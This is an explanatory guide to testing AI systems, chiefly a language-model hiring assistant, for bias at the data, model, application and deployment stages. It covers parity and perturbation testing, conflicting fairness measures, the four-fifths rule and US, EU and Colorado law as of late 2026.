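# Testing AI systems for bias at the data, model, application and deployment stages

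## What bias in an AI system is and the four stages at which it enters

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased when it systematically treats groups of people differently in ways that its purpose does not justify. Researchers have found bias in software that screens job applicants, predicts whether defendants will reoffend, recognises faces or writes text. Most testing concentrates on protected characteristics, such as sex, race, age and disability, for which the law forbids certain unequal treatment. Bias can enter at four stages: the data from which a system learns, the way developers build the model, the application built around the model, and deployment, when people use the application on real cases.

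In an invented example, a logistics company buys an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce new text. The assistant reads the CVs for a vacancy, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and answers the recruiter's questions, such as which applicants have run a night shift. Over a few months, 100 people under 35 and 100 people over 45 apply to be warehouse managers. The company invites 30 of the younger applicants and 15 of the older ones to interview. This gap may be bias, depending on whether it would persist and whether anything about the job explains it.

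### Noise, justified differences and bias

Language models often give different answers to the same question. If the assistant scores one CV at 64 in the morning and 71 in the afternoon, the applicant has reason to complain, but the variation favours no group as long as it affects everyone equally. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes random error, which balances out on average, from bias, which keeps distorting results in the same direction. The two are hard to tell apart in small groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard fairness measures often raise false alarms when an auditor splits people by several attributes at once, because each subgroup then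 contains so few people. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 30 to 15 among 200 applicants. If only six older people had applied and none had been invited, the company could have concluded very little.

A persistent gap can still have a good reason. If the job requires a forklift licence and fewer of the older applicants hold one, fewer of them should get through. For any gap that remains, Ferrara asks whether two people with the same job-relevant features are ranked differently because of their group. This test helps only if the features really are job-relevant. If an employer demands a degree for work that makes no use of it, the requirement explains the gap without justifying it. Someone has to judge which requirements are relevant, and for this reason Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias is not an objective property of a system and has meaning only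 against a stated goal or reference.

Published definitions of bias differ. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) compares several. One counts an unequal effect as bias only if it lacks "a justified reason". Another, from medicine, counts any systematic difference between prediction and truth that may hurt "all or some patients", so a system that is equally bad for everyone would qualify. Two reports of "no bias found" may therefore be based on different definitions.

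Schwartz and colleagues describe the distinction in US law between disparate treatment, in which a decision treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms one group. Disability discrimination doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a person may lose out on a job when a disability prevents them from completing an assessment in the form the employer chose, even if disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else.

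The harm also takes two forms. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use a distinction that Solon Barocas and colleagues drew in 2017. Allocative harm means that people lose an opportunity or resource, such as the interview. Representational harm means that a system stigmatises or stereotypes them. Suppose the recruiter asks for a summary of each candidate, and the assistant calls a man of 58 "set in his ways" without evidence. The description demeans him even if he gets the interview. Allocative harm gets more attention because it is easier to count. A chatbot that both scores and describes people can cause both kinds of harm at once, and a test that checks only the scores will miss any harm in the descriptions.

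### From text to product

A language-model product starts with data, mostly text from the web. In pre-training, the developer has a network predict the next word and adjusts its internal numbers after each error. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, describe the steps for OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on about 2.1 million examples of an instruction and a good response. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model on tasks whose answers a program can check.

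Another company usually then builds an application around the model. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. It may also add memory, filters and retrieval, which fetches documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. Deployment begins when people start using the application, for example when a recruiter opens it to review CVs.

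Other authors divide the process differently. Arias-Duart and colleagues compared nine schemes and found that they had data, model development and implementation in common. Some also include framing the problem beforehand and monitoring afterwards. A separate application stage is useful for language models because thousands of products can use the same model with entirely different instructions and documents. The boundary between the data and model stages is less clear, because post-training is further training on further data. The examples belong to the data stage, while the choice of objective, model size and training method belongs to the model stage.

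### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag, computer scientists at MIT, trace what goes wrong in machine learning to seven sources. The table lists each source with one of their examples and the stage where the source mainly belongs.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | The world is unequal, so even accurate data teach a harmful pattern | Word representations learned from news and web text tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men | Data |
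| Representation | The sample holds too little of some group | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used collection, come from the United States and 2.1% from India | Data |
| Measurement | A recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real thing, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch minority communities more closely | Data |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | A general language tool can mistake a local rapper's lyrics for aggression in the tweets of young people in Chicago | Model |
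| Learning | A training choice widens gaps in performance | Shrinking a model can cost the most accuracy on under-represented cases | Model |
| Evaluation | The benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with fixed scoring, does not resemble the people the system will meet | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks | Model |
| Deployment | People use the system for a purpose it was not built for, or in a way its builders did not foresee | Courts use scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence | Deployment |

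Evaluation bias is listed under the model stage because developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions, though the same mistake can spoil a test of the finished product. The application stage has no row of its own. The framework dates from 2021, before most chatbot products existed, but the sources of bias it describes also occur at this stage. A system prompt that tells the model to treat an unbroken work history as a sign of reliability introduces measurement bias, because work history is a poor proxy for the reliability of people who stopped work to raise children. Using a single scoring guide for every vacancy in the company can introduce aggregation bias.

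Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, in a Spanish hearing-loss study that Arias-Duart and colleagues examined, the standard list of occupations had no entry for homemakers. When the category was added, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into it. The omission could be classed as either measurement bias or historical bias.

The framework is useful for working out how to fix bias. Suresh and Guttag describe the process as a chain of functions. Let *X* be people's real qualities and *Y* the real outcome, such as being good at the job. A sampling function *s* selects the people in the dataset. Two measuring functions, *r* and *t*, turn *X* and *Y* into recorded features *X′* and labels *Y′*. Training produces a function *f* that predicts *Y′* from *X′*, and an evaluation function *k* measures its performance. A final function *h* combines the prediction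 with the surrounding context to produce a decision. Collecting more records, for example, changes only *s*.

Their example involves two colleagues at a hospital. A researcher's model misses too many heart attacks in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker's model for hiring lab technicians underrates women, so he adds more women's CVs, but this doesn't help. His labels are ratings by human assessors. The fault is in *t*, and each new CV comes with the same kind of rating.

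### What the map leaves out

The four stages begin with data collection. By then the organisation has already decided that it wants software to rank people, and who gets a say in the matter. Schwartz and colleagues argue in their NIST publication that the focus on statistical and computational bias, which arises in datasets and algorithms, has drawn attention away from two other categories. Systemic or institutional bias comes from an organisation's ordinary procedures and can arise without any prejudiced individual, when a majority follows existing rules. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of everyone involved, from the developer who picks the data to the manager who reads the score. Because these shortcuts are mostly unconscious, they warn against relying on awareness or human control to remove them. In the logistics company, somebody decided that the ideal warehouse manager resembles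 the last five, a decision that tests of the assistant will not examine.

The guidance is voluntary. NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the broader guide connected to its work on bias, after the White House told the agency in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

Testing one AI system at a time can't show whether many systems reject the same people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of synthetic applicants and counted the applicants whom at least nine of the ten would usually reject. Among the post-trained models, the share was 20.1% for applicants in the older group and 14.5% for those in the younger group. An employer that audits only its own assistant would miss that an applicant it rejects may be getting much the same judgment from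 every other company.

### The dispute over data

In June 2020, Twitter users shared a picture made by a program that sharpens blurred photographs. The program had turned a blurred but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that such systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. A long and bitter argument followed, partly about who was to blame. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, sensibly separates the question of blame from the question of where in the system the bias sits, since a flawed dataset may be nobody's fault and well-meaning programmers can build a skewed model.

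On the question of location, LeCun's side has good recent evidence. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved snapshots of models at different points in their training. They compared the probability that each snapshot gave to a stereotyped sentence (Italy is full of "lazy" people) and to its opposite ("diligent"). In one OLMo 2 model the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply within the first 7% or so of pre-training, then levelled off, and post-training barely moved it. The team also measured how strongly the words in each sentence go together in the training text, using pointwise mutual information:

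PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*) ) ]

The value is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Where the text favoured the stereotyped pairing more strongly, the models tended to favour it more strongly too. The correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) found something similar for cognitive biases, the reasoning errors that psychologists study in people. Models that shared a pre-trained base resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two model families compared, OLMo and T5, differ in architecture as well as training data.

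The opposing case starts from examples in which the data are fine. When Britain cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, an algorithm assigned A-level grades using each school's past results. Stinson recounts that the records were complete, but the model could not predict a top grade for a pupil whose school had never produced one. A cleaner example is k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into *k* clusters by minimising their total distance to the cluster centres. When set to find two clusters in data with one large, spread-out group and one small group far away, it can place both centres inside the large group. Researchers fixed this by changing the quantity the method minimises, without changing the data.

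Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem”*, adds that better design choices can cost less than comprehensive data collection. Repairing the data requires knowing beforehand which attribute will cause harm and having it reliably labelled throughout. *Bias in the Machine?* points out in its account of Hooker that these conditions are rarely met. Even when they are, a model can use a proxy for the attribute, such as graduation year for age.

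The newest evidence on this side comes from post-training. Bone and colleagues changed names and graduation dates on applications for 76 occupations and compared ten models before and after post-training. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift against them appeared in eight of the ten. The models also became better at judging applicants on skills and experience, so a developer who measured only selection quality would have seen an improvement. Gadhia and colleagues asked OLMo 3 for stories about workers without specifying their sex. The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning and 3.14 times after the last stage. The fine-tuning text contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of most of the 15 occupations leaned male.

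Data still matters, since fine-tuning examples are data too, but counting words in the corpus is not enough to predict how a model will behave. Results from Yahia and colleagues support this. They compared ten models trained on the same text from different random starting points, and the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 percentage points. Removing Reddit from another training mix brought gender scores closer to neutral but pushed race scores in opposite directions on two benchmarks. These findings do not really contradict those of Bone and colleagues, because a model's preference between two sentences can stay the same while its choice between two applicants changes. The models Yahia and colleagues tested, none larger than 13 billion parameters, were also mostly smaller than those in the hiring experiment. LeCun was probably right about where many stereotypes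 begin, but as advice on what to test and fix, his remark covers only one of the four stages.

### One unequal result, four causes

At the logistics company, 30 younger and 15 older applicants received invitations, and the two groups were equally qualified. At least four explanations fit those numbers.

The vendor may have fine-tuned the assistant on the company's past interview ratings, written by managers who marked older people down. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes how screening tools that learn from earlier hiring decisions pick up the preferences in them. Adding ten thousand more CVs rated by the same managers would not narrow the gap, but new ratings against agreed criteria might close it.

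The company may instead have had no such ratings, and the age penalty may have come from the model's general post-training, as in the experiment by Bone and colleagues. In that case, cleaning the company's own records won't remove the penalty. The company needs a different model or a developer willing to retrain this one.

In another version, the model treats complete CVs evenly, but the application passes on only the first two pages. People with 25 years of work experience write three or four pages and list their certificates at the end, so the model never receives the certificates. Replacing the model would not help, but a programmer could fix the page limit in an afternoon.

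Finally, bias can enter at deployment, when a recruiter treats applicants unequally even though the assistant's scores are fair. For example, she may accept a high score for a younger applicant but overrule one for an older applicant because she doubts that he will stay. Retraining the model cannot fix this, so the company would need to change how it reviews applications. Adding a second human reviewer could help, or it could make the bias worse.

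The company cannot tell from the invitation figures alone which of these explanations is right, but a few comparisons can help. If scores are equal but invitation rates differ, the bias enters at deployment. If scores differ, the company can give the model the full CVs directly, bypassing the application, to see whether the difference disappears. If the difference remains, the company can test a version of the model without its ratings to see whether those ratings caused it. There may also be two causes, in which case the gap narrows at one of these steps but does not close.

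## Choosing groups, measures and pass marks before testing

To find where its age gap arises, the logistics company has to make choices that it can't derive from the data, such as which applicants to compare and how large a difference matters. If it makes those choices after seeing the results, it can usually find some measure on which its assistant looks fair. For this reason, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to pick the risks and set the thresholds before they run any tests.

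### The decision and the people it could harm

The assistant's scores and its summaries of candidates need different tests. IMDA treats biased decisions and harmful content, including stereotypes, as separate risks. The tester checks decisions by comparing outcomes between groups, and checks content by measuring how often harmful content appears and how easily a user can elicit it. The company can also compare summaries between groups by asking a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it comments on the applicant's character without evidence from the CV.

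The tester has to write down which outcome harms the person being assessed, because this varies by system. Being selected helps a job applicant, but a benefits claimant selected by a fraud detector faces an investigation. The most worrying error is usually missing a qualified person in hiring and flagging an innocent person in fraud detection.

It also helps to decide whose outcomes to include. If an online form rejects everyone without a degree before the assistant scores applicants, a comparison of scored applicants will leave those people out.

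### Attributes that may not count

The list of groups to test can start with the characteristics protected by law. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, lists those in the UK's Equality Act 2010: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, pregnancy or maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The European Convention on Human Rights adds others, including language, political opinion and property. A company that recruits in several countries needs the combined list.

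Leslie and colleagues explain that British law forbids both direct and indirect discrimination, which correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact in the US. Deleting the protected attributes from the CVs would prevent neither, because proxies such as graduation year and first name would remain.

The company also needs a list of things that *should* affect the score. For the warehouse job, these might include the forklift licence and experience of running a shift. IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for biased decisions, reasoning that each use has its own definition of fairness, relevant characteristics and reference answers.

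Disability needs separate handling because British and American law both require employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. The tester should check that a request for a different test format changes the process but does not affect the score.

### Groups and combinations

Testing for age bias requires choosing where to divide the age groups. The company's figures compare people under 35 with people over 45, which leaves out everyone in between, and moving either boundary could widen or close the gap between the two groups. US federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, so 40 is an obvious dividing line for an American employer.

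Comparing one attribute at a time can hide a problem completely. Suppose 50 people from each of four groups apply, and the company invites 20 younger men, 30 younger women, 30 older men and 20 older women. Men and women each get 50 invitations per 100 applicants, and so do younger and older people. Yet older women get invitations at two-thirds the rate of younger women.

Testing every combination can leave too few people in each subgroup. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 subgroups, so 200 applicants would leave fewer than seven people in each on average. Groups that small produce the false alarms that Ferrara described. It is better to choose in advance a few combinations where there is some reason to expect trouble, and collect enough cases for those. Women over 45 who are returning to work after raising children would be a sensible choice here.

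### Parity testing and perturbation testing

Parity testing compares selection rates or error rates between groups. The company would put a set of real or realistic applications through the assistant and compare the share of each group that it recommends. The tester must know each applicant's group. Comparing error rates also requires ground truth, the answer that the tester takes as correct, which in this case is whether each applicant was qualified. Both are hard to get, because many applicants decline to state their ethnicity and the company never finds out how many of the applicants it rejected would have been good managers.

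In perturbation testing, the tester changes one attribute of a case and checks whether the output changes. For example, the tester changes the graduation year on a CV from 2015 to 1992 and submits both versions. The two versions should get the same score whatever the right score is, so the tester doesn't need to know whether the applicant is qualified. The tester can also invent the CVs, so the test doesn't require personal data. The tester needs to run each version repeatedly, because the assistant's score for an unchanged CV can vary by several points. The tester should also submit pairs of identical CVs and check whether the scores in the altered pairs differ by more.

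It is hard to change only an applicant's age in a CV. If the tester changes the graduation year to 1992 but keeps the same job history, the CV has 23 unexplained years, and the assistant may be penalising the gap rather than the age. If the tester fills those years with jobs, the older applicant has more experience. Neither version isolates age, but the tester can try both and report both results.

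The two methods can give different results for the same system. If the application cuts off each CV after two pages, a perturbation test on two-page CVs would miss the problem, because changing a date doesn't push text onto a third page. A parity test on real applications would find the gap, though not its cause. Conversely, an assistant might add points for age when a vacancy mentions experience and subtract as many when it mentions energy. If invitations balanced out over a year, a parity test would find no gap, but a perturbation test on each vacancy would show that age was changing scores.

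Perturbation testing is therefore better suited to finding direct discrimination, and parity testing to finding indirect discrimination. A company that only swaps names and dates on CVs, for example, has not tested for indirect discrimination.

### Four measures

Testers commonly use four measures for parity testing:

selection-rate ratio = (share of the group selected) / (share selected in the group with the highest share)

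true positive rate (TPR) = (qualified people selected) / (all qualified people)

false positive rate (FPR) = (unqualified people selected) / (all unqualified people)

positive predictive value (PPV) = (qualified people selected) / (all people selected)

Positive predictive value is also called precision. The selection-rate ratio is the only one of these measures that doesn't require ground truth.

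In an invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Of these, 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A screening tool selects 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 7 |
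| All selected | 52 | 31 |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 4/40 = 10% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 48/52 = 92% | 24/31 = 77% |

The selection-rate ratio is 31/52, or 0.60. A defender of the tool can point out that a qualified person has the same chance of selection in either group, while a critic can reply that group B gets 60 places for every 100 that go to group A. Precision also differs between the groups. A manager who interviews everyone the tool selects will find that 23% of the people it selects from group B are unqualified, against 8% from group A, and may start to distrust applicants from group B.

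A perfect tool would score even worse on the ratio, at 0.50, because it would select all 60 qualified people from A and all 30 from B. The flawed tool reaches 0.60 only because group B contains more unqualified people for it to select by mistake.

### Why the measures conflict

These numbers illustrate a general result. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then

PPV = *p* × TPR / [ *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR ]

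When two groups have the same error rates, the group with the smaller *p* gets the lower precision. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova rearranged this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

FPR = [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] × [ (1 − PPV) / PPV ] × TPR

If *p* differs between the groups and a tool has the same precision and the same true positive rate in both, its false positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person.

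In the example, equalising one measure would make others less equal. To raise precision in group B to 92% without missing more qualified people, the tool would have to select two unqualified people from that group instead of seven. Its false positive rate there would fall to 2.9%, against 10% in group A. It would select only 26 people from B, so the ratio would drop from 0.60 to 0.50. To raise the ratio to 0.80, the tool would have to select 42 people from B. Even if it found all 30 qualified people, the other 12 would be unqualified, so precision could not exceed 71%.

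In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for tools that give people a probability rather than a yes or no. They considered three fairness conditions. Scores should mean the same thing in every group, so that about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% are qualified. Qualified people should get the same average score in each group, and the same should be true of unqualified people. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups contain equal shares of qualified people. It can come close to meeting them only if one of those cases is close to true.

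Both papers arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The developer answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, but at least one of the measures had to differ between the groups because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended within two years.

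These proofs show that when the groups differ in *p*, an imperfect tool will fail at least one of these tests, not that fairness is impossible. They also take *p* as given, which a tester shouldn't do. The COMPAS data, for example, recorded arrests rather than crimes. In the hiring example, suppose assessors had marked down group B, and 30 of its 70 "unqualified" applicants were in fact qualified. If the tool selected 10% of those 30, it would pick three. Group B would then have 60 qualified people, of whom the tool found 27, so the actual true positive rate would be 45%. The company's records would still show 80%, the same as for group A.

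The tester first has to find out where the labels came from. If the labels are reliable, the company can choose its main measure by the harm it most wants to avoid. For the warehouse job, that harm is turning away good older applicants, so the true positive rate is the best choice. For a fraud detector, it would be the false positive rate. Precision deserves more weight when someone, such as a doctor, reads the score as a probability and acts on it. If the labels can't be trusted, the selection-rate ratio is the only one of the four measures the tester can use, and the tester has to examine job-relevant differences separately.

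The company should publish the other measures beside the main one, because they show what it gave up by choosing that one. It should also know which fixes the law allows. Since 1991 the US Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so an American employer cannot raise a low ratio by lowering the cut-off for one of these groups.

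### Pass marks and the four-fifths rule

IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all applications because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry desk, so each organisation has to set its own. The best-known ready-made threshold is the four-fifths rule, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

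The invented tool fails, with a ratio of 0.60. The logistics company's invitations, with a ratio of 0.50, would also fail, although the Guidelines do not cover age. Failing does not prove that an employer has discriminated, because the employer can still show that its procedure is related to the job. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count against an employer that passes if the gap is both statistically and practically significant.

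In small samples the rule is close to useless on its own. Suppose an even-handed tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and ten people apply from each of two groups. In 56% of such samples, one group's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's. With 100 people in each group, this still happens about 12% of the time. Under the Guidelines, a larger gap may not count when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, but people who quote the rule often omit this exception.

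Large samples have the opposite problem. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 people from one group and 4,250 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.85 and the tool passes, even though chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 750 people.

The rule's result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. Suppose a benefits office approves 98% of one group's claims and 90% of another's. The ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which passes comfortably. But refusals are what harm people, and the office refuses the second group's claims five times as often.

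A better pass mark accounts for both the size of the gap and how much of it chance could explain, which depends on the number of cases. Perturbation testing needs a different kind of threshold. The company might require that changing an applicant's apparent age shift the average score by no more than one point and reverse no more recommendations than resubmitting an unchanged CV does. The one-point limit is a judgment about how large a shift matters to applicants near the cut-off, and the company should record both the limit and the reason for it.

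### What the law requires as of December 2026

The main laws on the subject leave most of these choices to companies.

| Law | Duty to test for bias | Measure | Pass mark | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 14 | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems | None | None | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools | Selection-rate ratio, or a version of it for scores | None | Enforcement began in July 2023 |
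| Colorado's law on automated decisions | No | None | None | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | No express duty | Selection-rate ratio, in the Uniform Guidelines | Four-fifths, as a rule of thumb | Act in force; Guidelines facing withdrawal |

In the EU, the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The Commission's *Article 14* page, which covers human oversight, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits and stay aware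 of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against one's own evidence.

For the logistics company's assistant, these duties fall mainly on the vendor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to the dates in the table. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

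Testers can already use another provision of the amendment, Article 4a, which lets companies process specially protected personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Age and sex don't belong to this category, so ordinary data protection rules govern them. A company must be able to explain why synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It therefore makes sense to run perturbation tests on invented CVs first and record which questions remain unanswered. The article permits companies that merely use an AI system to look for bias but does not require them to.

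New York City comes closest to prescribing a method. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a figure of 0.50, although that figure would be useful evidence for anyone suing under another law. Audits need not cover age or disability, so yearly audits of the logistics company's assistant could miss the age gap.

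In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, with a law that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), instead requires companies to tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them, such as a hiring or loan decision. If the decision is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. On request, it must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", by someone who looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output.

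The bill doesn't require anyone to test for bias, but it gives both developers and the companies using their tools a reason to. Existing discrimination law still applies, courts must divide fault between the two, and the bill generally voids contract terms that shift this liability from one to the other. The enforcement date in the table is uncertain. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported after the signing that a court stay would delay enforcement until 14 days after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI.

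US federal policy has turned against the idea behind parity testing. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, are unconstitutional. The department's lawyers argued that if employers are liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, they will hire by race to avoid liability.

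The worked example gives this worry some support, because a perfect tool failed the four-fifths rule and an employer determined to pass would have had to select people by group. But the Guidelines also tell employers how to defend a gap in selection rates. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, describes them as the standard framework for showing that a procedure with unequal effects is job-related and necessary to the business. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) also treats whether a screening device measures what the job requires as the central legal question. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that until Congress passes new laws, traditional civil rights law is one of the few means of holding employers to account for automated hiring.

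The opinion changes less than its language suggests. It lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that it neither amends Title VII nor ends private and state-law claims. But the Guidelines themselves may be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Anyone citing the four-fifths rule as federal policy should first check whether the EEOC has issued the final rule.

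Employers now have to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says the opinion has complicated that decision. An employer that stops will have fewer awkward documents in its files, but it will have no evidence that its tool measures what the job requires, and rejected applicants can still sue.

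## Checking the training data

Suppose the vendor of the logistics company's assistant fine-tuned it on 3,000 of the company's past applications, each with an interview rating from a manager. The company can read every row of this data. The base model was trained on a huge collection of web text that the company, and perhaps the vendor, will never see. Bias gets into both datasets in much the same ways, but a tester has to check them differently.

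### An unequal past

If managers marked older applicants down for years, the company's records of those ratings are still accurate, so ordinary data cleaning won't find any errors to correct.

Web data can also exaggerate an inequality or show one that doesn't exist. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared online media with US census data, which show no systematic age difference between working men and women. In almost 1.4 million pictures and videos, mostly from five large platforms including YouTube and the film database IMDb, women consistently looked younger than men. In datasets that recorded celebrities' true ages, the gap was 6.5 years on IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. Celebrities are a poor guide to the workforce, but the pattern also appeared in pictures of ordinary occupations and in nine language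 models trained on internet text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be associated with older people, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories such as "intern" and "chief of staff".

The team then looked for the same distortion in CVs. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. Most were for applicants with male or female names of similar popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. ChatGPT also scored the CVs from 1 to 100 and gave older applicants higher scores. Each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years the difference is only 1.2 points, but it could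 decide the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off.

GPT-4o mini is far weaker than current models, so these numbers may not hold for them. It is also unclear from the study how the association gets from the web into a model's scores. The preference for older applicants contrasts with the hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues, in which post-training made most models less likely to call back older people. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had written the CVs itself and could give older applicants more experience. A tester therefore can't infer from stereotypes in the training data which applicants a model will favour.

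The distortion also affects people's beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 Americans search for images online and then estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Participants who had picked an image of a woman in an occupation estimated its average age as 1.75 years lower than a control group who had searched for unrelated things such as apples. People with such beliefs then rate applicants and write web pages, and those ratings and pages become later training data.

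### Missing groups and misleading averages

A model can be accurate on average and still fail a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of cases and the model gets 40% of them wrong, against 10% for everyone else:

overall error = 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%

Overall accuracy is still 88.5%. If the model were as accurate for the small group as for everyone else, overall accuracy would be 90%, so a fourfold error rate in that group lowers it by only 1.5 points. Training does little to correct this, because most methods reduce the average error. Cutting the large group's error rate by one point lowers the average error 19 times as much as the same cut for the small group.

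Groups are often missing from training data for mundane reasons. In the Spanish health studies that Arias-Duart and colleagues examined, most participants lived in cities because the hospitals were there, and one study used data from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. Healthy volunteers also tended to be younger than patients, so a model could learn to recognise age rather than disease. To notice this, a tester has to count the people in each age group separately for patients and healthy volunteers.

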